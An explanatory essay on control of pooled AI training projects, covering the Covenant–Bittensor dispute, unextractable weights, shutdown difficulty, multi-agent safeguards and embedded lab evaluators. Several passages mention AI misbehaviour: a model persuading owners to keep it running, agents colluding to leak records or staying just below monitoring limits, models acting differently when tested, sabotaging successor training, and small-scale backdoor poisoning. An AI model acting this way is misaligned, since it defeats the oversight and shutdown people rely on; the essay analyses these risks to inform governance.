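A public dispute over control of a pooled project broke out in April 2026, a month after Covenant AI published Covenant-72B. Bittensor, the blockchain network that paid the model's contributors, consists of subnets that each reward a particular kind of work. It issues new tokens, called TAO, and divides these "emissions" among the subnets. Each subnet also has its own tradable token. Covenant ran three subnets: Templar for pretraining, Basilica for computing power, and Grail for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

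On 9 April, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes him as calling the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". He made four specific accusations against Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder. Steeves answered them the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

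| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets. | He has no power to do so. He sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affected emissions as anyone's sale would. |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability. |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure on his own authority. | He did not know what this referred to. |
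| He used large, visible token sales to apply pressure. | He sold less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the same right to trade as anyone. |

TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours of Dare's announcement. According to *The Bittensor Schism*, published by the Bittensor community news outlet TAO Daily, Dare also sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of posting it. Many members saw the exit as a planned cash-out. The owner of another subnet said Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and given them to Dare along with start-up money.

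Dare was right about the formal structure. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other privileged operations, and token holders have no on-chain vote. Any two of the keyholders can act together. Bittensor described this as a "centralized model" in its roadmap before the dispute began. According to the December 2024 edition of *Governance*, a proposal also needed approval from more than half of a senate of leading delegates. Bittensor has since removed the senate.

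How much power Steeves has over the keyholders is less clear. He did not answer that accusation, but his silence does not prove it. The two accounts of the emissions may describe the same event, because a large holder can reduce a subnet's income just by selling its token. Steeves admits the sales and the temporary limit on moderation, but outsiders cannot tell whether he meant them as punishment.

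Covenant left with its staff, its methods and a model whose weights were already public. But it gave up the token payments that had attracted contributors to its runs, and those payments are much harder to copy than code.

### Votes in proportion to tokens

Steeves's remedy was to let token holders take a subnet away from its owner. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* describes a plan to begin with Covenant's three subnets. Steeves, one of the largest holders of Templar's token, said he would lock up his holdings to take part.

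The rule took effect in July. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains that a holder who locks tokens gains "conviction", which grows with time. For a permanent lock, after t days,

conviction = locked tokens × (1 − e^(−t/43))

so it reaches 63 per cent of the locked amount after 43 days and 86 per cent after 86. Under the version in Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026), a challenger can take over a subnet that is at least a year old by holding more conviction than anyone else and more than 18 per cent of the eligible tokens. Someone who locked 20 per cent would need 43 × ln(10) ≈ 99 days to pass that threshold, and someone who locked 30 per cent would need 39.

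The owner's tokens count in full immediately, and any challenge is visible throughout, so an owner with enough money can always stay ahead. In August the existing owner led on all 88 subnets that were old enough for the rule to apply. The rule may rescue a subnet whose owner has lost interest, but it is a weak check on a rich owner. It also gives power to token holders whether or not they did any of the work, so a contributor who trains for months and sells the tokens to pay for electricity ends up with no say.

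The three keyholders can still change the rule. Upgrades changed the takeover threshold twice in August. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that a broader voting system would arrive that summer. Bittensor's *Releases* lists upgrades up to October 2026, but not the voting system.

The planned system would limit the keyholders without giving ordinary contributors much power. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* lets up to 20 appointed people make proposals and requires two of the three keyholders to approve each proposal. A second group of at most 32 people, drawn from the most successful subnet owners and the largest token holders, then has one or two days to object. The proposal passes unless at least 51 per cent vote against it, so not voting has the same effect as voting for it.

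### What Pluralis controlled in its own run

Pluralis's 2026 run used no blockchain, and the company controlled more of it directly. Besides the first and last stages of the model and the machines that averaged the weights, Pluralis ran:

- the Authorizer, the only way into the run, whose hardware requirements, admission rate and capacity limits the company could change at any time;

- the stored copies of each stage that newcomers downloaded;
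- the monitoring services and the public dashboard.

Some of this had good engineering reasons. If a contributor's machine had vanished while averaging part of the weights, every other machine in that stage would have kept its own unaveraged values for that part. Because machines checked each other's credentials, training could survive a short failure of the Authorizer, but a long one would have ended the run once the credentials expired.

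Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever possesses the full weights applies to the contributors, whose machines each held one stage of the model. Pluralis had its own machines in all seven stages and saved copies of the stages, so it must have been able to assemble the whole model. In Covenant-72B, every node held a full copy. That project was centralized mainly in the scoring system that selected updates and the network that paid for them.

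### Working groups, consortia and public laboratories

Other collective projects have tried, or proposed, to divide control without a token:

| | Who can change the rules | Who holds the weights | What a departing member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | The organisers and working groups | Anyone who downloads them | The published model, but none of the computing grant |
| Project Tapestry | Not yet settled | Each partner holds the shared base and its own version | Both, but no later updates to the base |
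| AI Potluck | The people who choose the components, and each component's maintainers | Whoever holds each component | Its own component |
| A "CERN for AI" | Member governments | The laboratory, and everyone if it publishes them | Published results, but no share of the computers |

BigScience worked largely through discussion, which suited a project with one grant and one planned model. Its participants also tried to govern the model after release through the BLOOM licence, which lets anyone use the weights free of charge but forbids 13 kinds of use. Developers have to pass these restrictions on with any model they derive from BLOOM. Enforcement is doubtful. BigScience was a loose collaboration that never became a legal entity, so it had no standing organisation to detect violations or pay for lawsuits.

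Tapestry expects to train repeatedly, so it has to decide who may change the shared base. Partners submit weight updates, and reviewers with the same kind of rights as open-source maintainers would accept or reject them. The AI Alliance's workshop report also describes a version history that would let maintainers reverse a bad update, though later training makes an update hard to reverse cleanly.

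Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic, who helped organise the Tapestry workshop, calls the guiding principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should lose what they helped build because another member changes its strategy. He wants both the architecture and the contracts to guarantee this. A partner with its own copy of the base and a locally trained version is well protected against losing today's model, but much less protected against reviewers rejecting its future updates. It could train a competing base alone, but would then have to pay for a new run. Reviewers therefore hold most of the power to capture the project. The AI Alliance requires its projects to meet rules on openness, transparency and governance, but Tapestry was still working out its own legal structure and funding after the workshop.

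At the same workshop, Ayah Bdeir of Current AI, which funds public-interest AI infrastructure, compared good collaboration to a potluck, where each guest brings a different dish. AI Potluck takes its name from this idea. Its *AI built and owned by the public* describes a complete AI product assembled entirely from open-source components. This is closer to ordinary software than to a shared training run, so contributors should be able to leave more easily. The others can keep using the last version of a departing contributor's component under its licence, or replace it. The exception is the language model, which somebody still has to train.

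A public laboratory could pay for that training. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open weights are of little use to most people without the computers to run them, and that companies often keep the surrounding tools private. Under proposals for a "CERN for AI", governments would share the cost of a large laboratory, as they do for particle physics. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, although richer members pay more. A similar arrangement would give small countries influence, but individual contributors would have to act through their governments.

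Supporters disagree about who should receive the models. In 2023 LAION, a non-profit group that publishes training datasets, petitioned for a public facility with about 100,000 AI processors to build open-source models. The same year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Both would be collectively funded, but a country that left MAGIC could not take the model weights or legally build comparable models.

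### Open weights or weights that nobody can copy

Publishing the weights protects everyone's right to leave, but it makes it hard to pay the people who trained the model, because any company can sell access to it without sharing the income. Pluralis wants to solve this by making the weights impossible to extract. Its *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* proposes giving contributors partial ownership of the model in proportion to the training they do. Users would have to go through the network, and the owners would share the income. Pluralis hopes that someone with a good idea and no money could then attract enough computing power to train at frontier scale.

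Splitting the model between machines is not enough, because a patient thief could hold one stage this month and another the next. Pluralis's method therefore scrambles the stages repeatedly in a way that cancels out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by A and the next multiplies the result by B. For a random invertible matrix R,

A → RA
B → BR⁻¹
(BR⁻¹)(RA) = BA

The complete model still gives the same answers, but stages copied at different times no longer work together. As an example with single numbers, suppose A = 2 and B = 3, so the correct product is 6. Scrambling with R = 5 multiplies A by 5 and divides B by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6. Scrambling the original numbers with R = 0.5 gives 1 and 6. The product of each pair is still 6, but a thief who combines the 10 from the first pair with the 6 from the second gets 60.

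The method cannot stop someone who holds every stage at once. If a network assigned machines at random to seven stages, a person with 10 machines would cover all seven about 10 per cent of the time, and a person with 20 machines about 70 per cent of the time. The network would therefore need to stop one person from posing as several people, or keep some stages on trusted machines, as Pluralis did.

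Backups are another difficulty. If all the machines in one stage fail, the network loses that part of the model unless someone has a copy. But a custodian who can read the copies of every stage can assemble the weights. Encrypting the copies and splitting the keys among several custodians would help, but the contributors would have to trust those custodians not to collude.

Even if no one can extract the weights, a competitor can reduce their value by training a model on the network's answers. Users lose most of the advantages of open weights because they cannot inspect the model, run it privately or fine-tune it on their own machines. Contributors who leave keep a claim on future income but cannot take a working model with them, and the claim is worth little if the network closes. Unextractable weights may therefore help fund a model, but they make its contributors more dependent on whoever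 runs the network.

A licence could be a less drastic compromise. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and a collective could use a similar clause to charge large companies while everyone else uses the model free. A licence needs an owner that contributors trust, as well as the contracts and courts that Pluralis wants ownership to work without. *If open source is to win, it must go public* points out that Meta's licence is explicitly revocable, so a collective would have to promise not to withdraw its own.

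### How a company divides control

Companies also separate the people who supply resources from the people who decide. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of the shares but holds a majority of the votes, because nearly all his shares carry ten votes each and publicly traded shares carry one.

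If a founder owns 13 per cent of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has (13 × 10) ÷ (13 × 10 + 87) ≈ 60 per cent of the votes, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Meta's other shareholders thus have almost as little say over its models as Pluralis's contributors had over Pluralis-8B. Meta's structure has one clear advantage over Bittensor's, because Meta publishes how many votes each share carries, while outsiders cannot tell how much power Steeves has over the keyholders. Shareholders who object can sell, but they cannot take the weights and start again. Members of BigScience could do that from the day of release if they had access to another supercomputer.

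## Which path is easier to make safe

A contributor who can leave a project with a copy of its model can keep running that copy after everyone else has decided it is dangerous. Supporters of single-lab development therefore treat central control as a safeguard. A company can test a model before the public uses it, delay its release, correct its faults or withdraw it, and it is clear who is legally responsible if the model does harm. Supporters of collective development reply that outsiders then have to trust the company to do these things. They want many people to inspect the data and methods, power to be shared, and models to reflect more than one company's values.

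### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed most of these arguments before large language models existed. He separated the control problem from the political problem. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that control such systems to use them for the common good. Openness, by which he mainly meant publishing code and research promptly, affects both.

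His chief worry was a closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks, and it risks being overtaken if it slows down. Suppose making an otherwise finished AI system safe takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do this and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead will fall behind a less careful competitor. A safeguard that makes the system much slower creates the same problem.

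Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and it lets outsiders correct insiders' optimism. Bostrom suggested that developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its ability, because they get much more objective feedback about ability. He therefore favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and governance, but had serious doubts about openness in code and science once very advanced AI was near.

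Events since then support much of his analysis, but secrecy doesn't guarantee a comfortable lead. The leading labs now keep many of their methods secret, yet by Raschka's measure the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed one in December 2026. If a leading lab paused for Bostrom's six months while others kept their pace, open-weight developers would overtake its public models halfway through, though perhaps not its unreleased ones. Open-weight releases have made the race closer, as Bostrom would have expected, though most came from companies rather than collective projects.

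Bostrom also pointed out that a developer's openness is not a credible promise to share if the developer can stop publishing at any time. OpenAI, for example, later kept the weights of its leading models private, though Bostrom had described openness as part of its brand identity.

He doubted that a large number of AI systems would keep each other in check. Systems built from the same code may share a flaw, and rivalry between them gives them no reason to protect people. This objection has become more relevant as developers such as Cursor and Prime Intellect build on a few open-weight models. A hidden fault in a popular base model could survive in many products that seem independent.

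### Long's case for pooled training

Alexander Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that pooled training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. He gives three main reasons:

- The data and training methods would be public, so users could look for dangerous behaviour that somebody had planted in the model or that had developed unnoticed.
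- Developers would have less reason to race, because joining the largest shared run would give them a better model than they could build alone.
- Nobody could take the weights out of the network, so nobody could strip away the model's safeguards without the other owners' agreement.

Public data would help investigators, but Long overstates the benefit when he writes that it removes the risk of poisoned models entirely. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and that many could go unnoticed among trillions of published tokens. Long's argument about racing depends on pooled networks outgrowing the companies, because until then a pooled network is one more competitor.

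The transparency he promises also conflicts with his wish to restrict access to the weights. Outsiders could study how the model was trained and what it outputs, but not the model itself. They would have roughly the same access as an AI company's customers if the company also published its training methods.

Long's concern about concentrated power is more convincing. He imagines schools everywhere using AI tutors built on a few companies' models. When a pupil asks whether oligopolies are bad, the answer would come from much the same source in every classroom. Shared ownership would give more people a say in that answer, but it wouldn't necessarily make answers more varied, because a pooled training run still produces one model. jneums also found little reliable evidence that training on local text changes how a model behaves.

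### When nobody can stop a run

Long calls the difficulty of shutting down a pooled model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a pooled model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. Stopping it would require nearly all the owners to withdraw their machines within a short time. They would lose income, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income. A model that was good at influencing people might also persuade owners to stay or recruit new ones.

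A simple calculation shows how much agreement a shutdown would take. Suppose a model has s stages with m machines in each, and each owner obeys a request to disconnect with probability c. The model survives if every stage keeps at least one machine:

P(model survives) = (1 − cᵐ)ˢ

With ten machines in each of seven stages, the results are:

| Chance that each owner obeys | Chance that the model survives |
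|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 90% | 5% |

This assumes that the owners decide independently and that the remaining machines cannot change stages. If those machines could change stages and had saved copies of the missing parts, the model would survive much more often. Shutdown is harder still when every node holds the whole model, as in Covenant-72B. If 70 owners each had a 99 per cent chance of deleting their copy, the chance that at least one copy remained would be 51 per cent.

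Every large pooled run so far has remained under someone's control. Pluralis could have ended its 2026 run by switching off its own machines, which held the first and last stages. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) found in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that no training system was fully decentralised, though some companies had made this their goal. Runs will become harder to control as these companies succeed in removing the organiser.

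Better checks on contributors could make a dangerous training run harder to stop. Long points out that if a network checks only a sample of the work, outsiders could halt such a run by repeatedly paying to join and submitting bad updates. A network that could easily catch every bad update would remove this option, perhaps leaving only physical measures such as cutting communication lines. Sabotage is a poor safeguard in any case, because it could equally stop a harmless run and does nothing about a finished model that is already answering requests.

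Published weights create a related problem, since nobody can recall them. When a company corrects a model that it runs on its own servers, every user gets the new version, but users of an open-weight model can keep the old copy even after its developer publishes a correction. Kryś and colleagues consider this less serious than a network without an off switch, because large-scale use still needs specialised computers that are mostly in big data centres, where authorities can intervene. Their argument is less reassuring about harm that takes only a single server.

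### Regulations that assume large data centres

Several proposals for governing AI depend on the fact that large training runs have needed large, expensive buildings:

- Compute thresholds apply extra duties to models that took more than a set number of FLOP to train. They treat compute as a rough guide to what a model can do.
- Shutdown powers assume that officials can find the computers and the person in charge of them.
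- Checks by cloud companies assume that these companies can identify the customers who rent enough processors for a large run.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two developments that challenge these assumptions. They call a training run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates computers at distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the computers without a central coordinator. Both use methods such as DiLoCo, but a distributed run still has an owner whom a regulator can question.

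Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think fears about companies' distributed runs are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre compute to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments can track their chip purchases, and large sites with fibre links are hard to build in secret. Reinforcement learning could weaken this argument, because its computers need to exchange updates less often and so depend less on such sites.

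A permissionless decentralised project has to advertise to attract contributors, so a regulator could probably find it more easily than a secret project inside a company. It would be harder to find somebody with the power to obey an order. Compute thresholds also miss these projects at present because the projects are too small. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about twenty times what Covenant-72B used. Leaving them out is reasonable if compute is a good guide to danger, but rules that count only pretraining will miss abilities that a model gains later from reinforcement learning or from training on a stronger model's answers.

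Kryś and colleagues propose combining identity checks on cloud customers, workload monitoring and mechanisms built into chips, and say work on these is moving too slowly. They also want better estimates of how much compute people could pool, and suggest that export controls could cover memory and the networking equipment inside servers as well as processors. They expect chip controls to remain useful because the new methods change where training can happen without reducing the compute it needs.

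They do not argue that governments should suppress decentralised projects, and they think intervention may be unnecessary if pooled models stay well behind the frontier and society's defences improve. They judge a project by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing technology. By that test, the pooled models of 2026 give little reason for special rules, because they add almost nothing to what anyone can do with the far stronger open-weight models that companies have released.

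### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

A composite system can be hard to make safe even if every agent in it has an off switch. Suppose one agent is allowed to read a company's customer records but can't send messages outside the company, while another can send messages but can't read the records. Each passes its own safety test, but if the first gives the second a helpful summary of the records, together they can leak private information that neither could have leaked alone.

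Testers cannot try every combination of agents. A network of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and its members may change every day. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may collude without planning to. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by reacting to the market, without exchanging messages. When many agents each contribute a small part of a harmful result, it may also be impossible to tell which agent or owner was responsible.

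Because patchwork AGI could appear without anyone having designed it, Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for the whole network. They propose four layers of protection:

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Tie each agent to a legal owner, require deposits for risky jobs, log actions, and pause activity when it rises suspiciously fast | Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and each connection to it is a possible route for harm |
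| Agent standards | Admit only agents that resist manipulation, work inside their own restricted environment and stop on command | A stop order also has to reach every subtask that an agent has given to others |
| Monitoring | Watch for collusion, sudden gains in ability and concentrations of computing power, with human overseers who can intervene | Agents act faster than people can check, and may learn to stay just below a known limit |
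| Regulation | Assign liability, require insurance, prevent monopolies and coordinate national rules | Anyone who captures the central enforcement system can disable it or turn it to their own ends |

Market design is the most original layer. It would charge agents for the trouble they cause others. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, for example, would pay a higher fee, because the clutter makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Prices could also help with a problem that safety standards create. Careful agents cost more to run, so customers may choose careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay extra for agents with a safety certificate, which they might do if those agents were cheaper to insure.

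The four layers together are much stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses a tenth of dangerous events independently, all four miss

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one event in 10,000. But if one event in a hundred can defeat all four layers at once, the system misses about one in a hundred. Such shared failures are plausible here. AI systems would help to judge completed work, monitor the network and test its members, and if they all came from the same base model as the agents they supervised, they might share a blind spot.

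Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may still be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because regulators can set rules for exchanges between agents but cannot easily read a model's internal reasoning. This argument works well for composite systems whose agents send readable messages through recorded channels. It is weaker when the agents communicate privately or each agent is itself a powerful model, because their reasoning is then still hidden.

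The plan also needs someone to run the market and keep unsafe agents out. A company or a consortium could do this for its own network. But Tomašev and colleagues worry most about general intelligence that emerges unplanned among agents with many unrelated owners. Those owners have no obvious reason to join a restricted market with fees and deposits, so regulators or insurers would have to make them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that many of their measures are not yet fully developed, so the proposal is better treated as a research programme than as evidence that composite systems are safe.

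### Do labs use their control?

A single lab clearly has the power to stop, but it is much less certain that it will if stopping would seriously harm its own interests. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter *AISN #86*, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cite Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

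Anthropic can still pause without a promise to do so. Bostrom's account of racing also offers a reasonable case against promising, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the decision not to promise weakens the argument that outsiders can rely on a lab's self-restraint. A company will be most tempted to drop a commitment to pause when competition puts a company that pauses at a serious disadvantage, which is also when the commitment matters most.

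More encouragingly, labs have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. A model may cause harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

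Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

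METR's study of research at Anthropic, published three weeks later, shows how much those redactions matter. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say which important evidence was missing, but most of the key evidence was redacted, so readers could not check its expert opinion. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

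OpenAI made narrower arrangements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards.
- METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
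- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, also found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. For instance, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats its right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

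Critics also question the evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that many evaluation groups share board members, donors and former employers, including the labs. These ties make it risky to rely on evaluators from a single network, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and people who have worked at a lab may know best where to look. Commercial evaluators raise a similar concern. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A firm with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab it evaluates.

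These arrangements come close to what Bostrom recommended, because outsiders can examine a project's safety without the project having to publish methods that would help its rivals. They make it harder for a lab to hide a problem, but the lab still decides whether to delay or withdraw a model.

Anyone can download and test an open model such as Covenant-72B without permission, and other people can repeat the test. But thorough evaluation takes skilled people and a lot of computing, and open access doesn't provide the money for either. A volunteer project may have thousands of potential inspectors and nobody with the time. The labs have more money for this work, but also much more reason to hide the results.

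### What evidence would favour either side

A good test of the labs is whether they would delay or withdraw a valuable model because an evaluator found a serious problem with it. Doing so would be stronger evidence for central control if a competitor stood to gain from the delay and the evaluator could publish enough for others to judge the decision. Releasing a model despite a clear warning would be strong evidence against relying on central control.

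The most useful evidence for collective projects would be outsiders finding a dangerous fault in an open model after a well-funded lab had missed the same fault in its own. How quickly people replaced their copies with a corrected version would also matter. If most users were still running the faulty model six months later, finding the fault would have done limited good.

Pooled projects could study the No-Off Problem before an emergency by practising shutdowns. An organiser could announce a drill, ask every contributor to disconnect, and publish how many did so within an hour and whether the remaining machines could still run the model. Repeating the drill while payments continued would show how much being paid affects whether people disconnect. If the network reliably stopped under those conditions, that would partly address Long's objection to his own proposal, though people might behave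 differently if the model were worth billions.

For composite systems, researchers could certify a set of agents one by one, let them work in many groups, and see whether the individual results predicted how often the groups caused harm. They could then add the proposed safeguards one at a time and see whether each caught failures that the others missed. If the same failures got past every safeguard, adding more of the same kind would help little.
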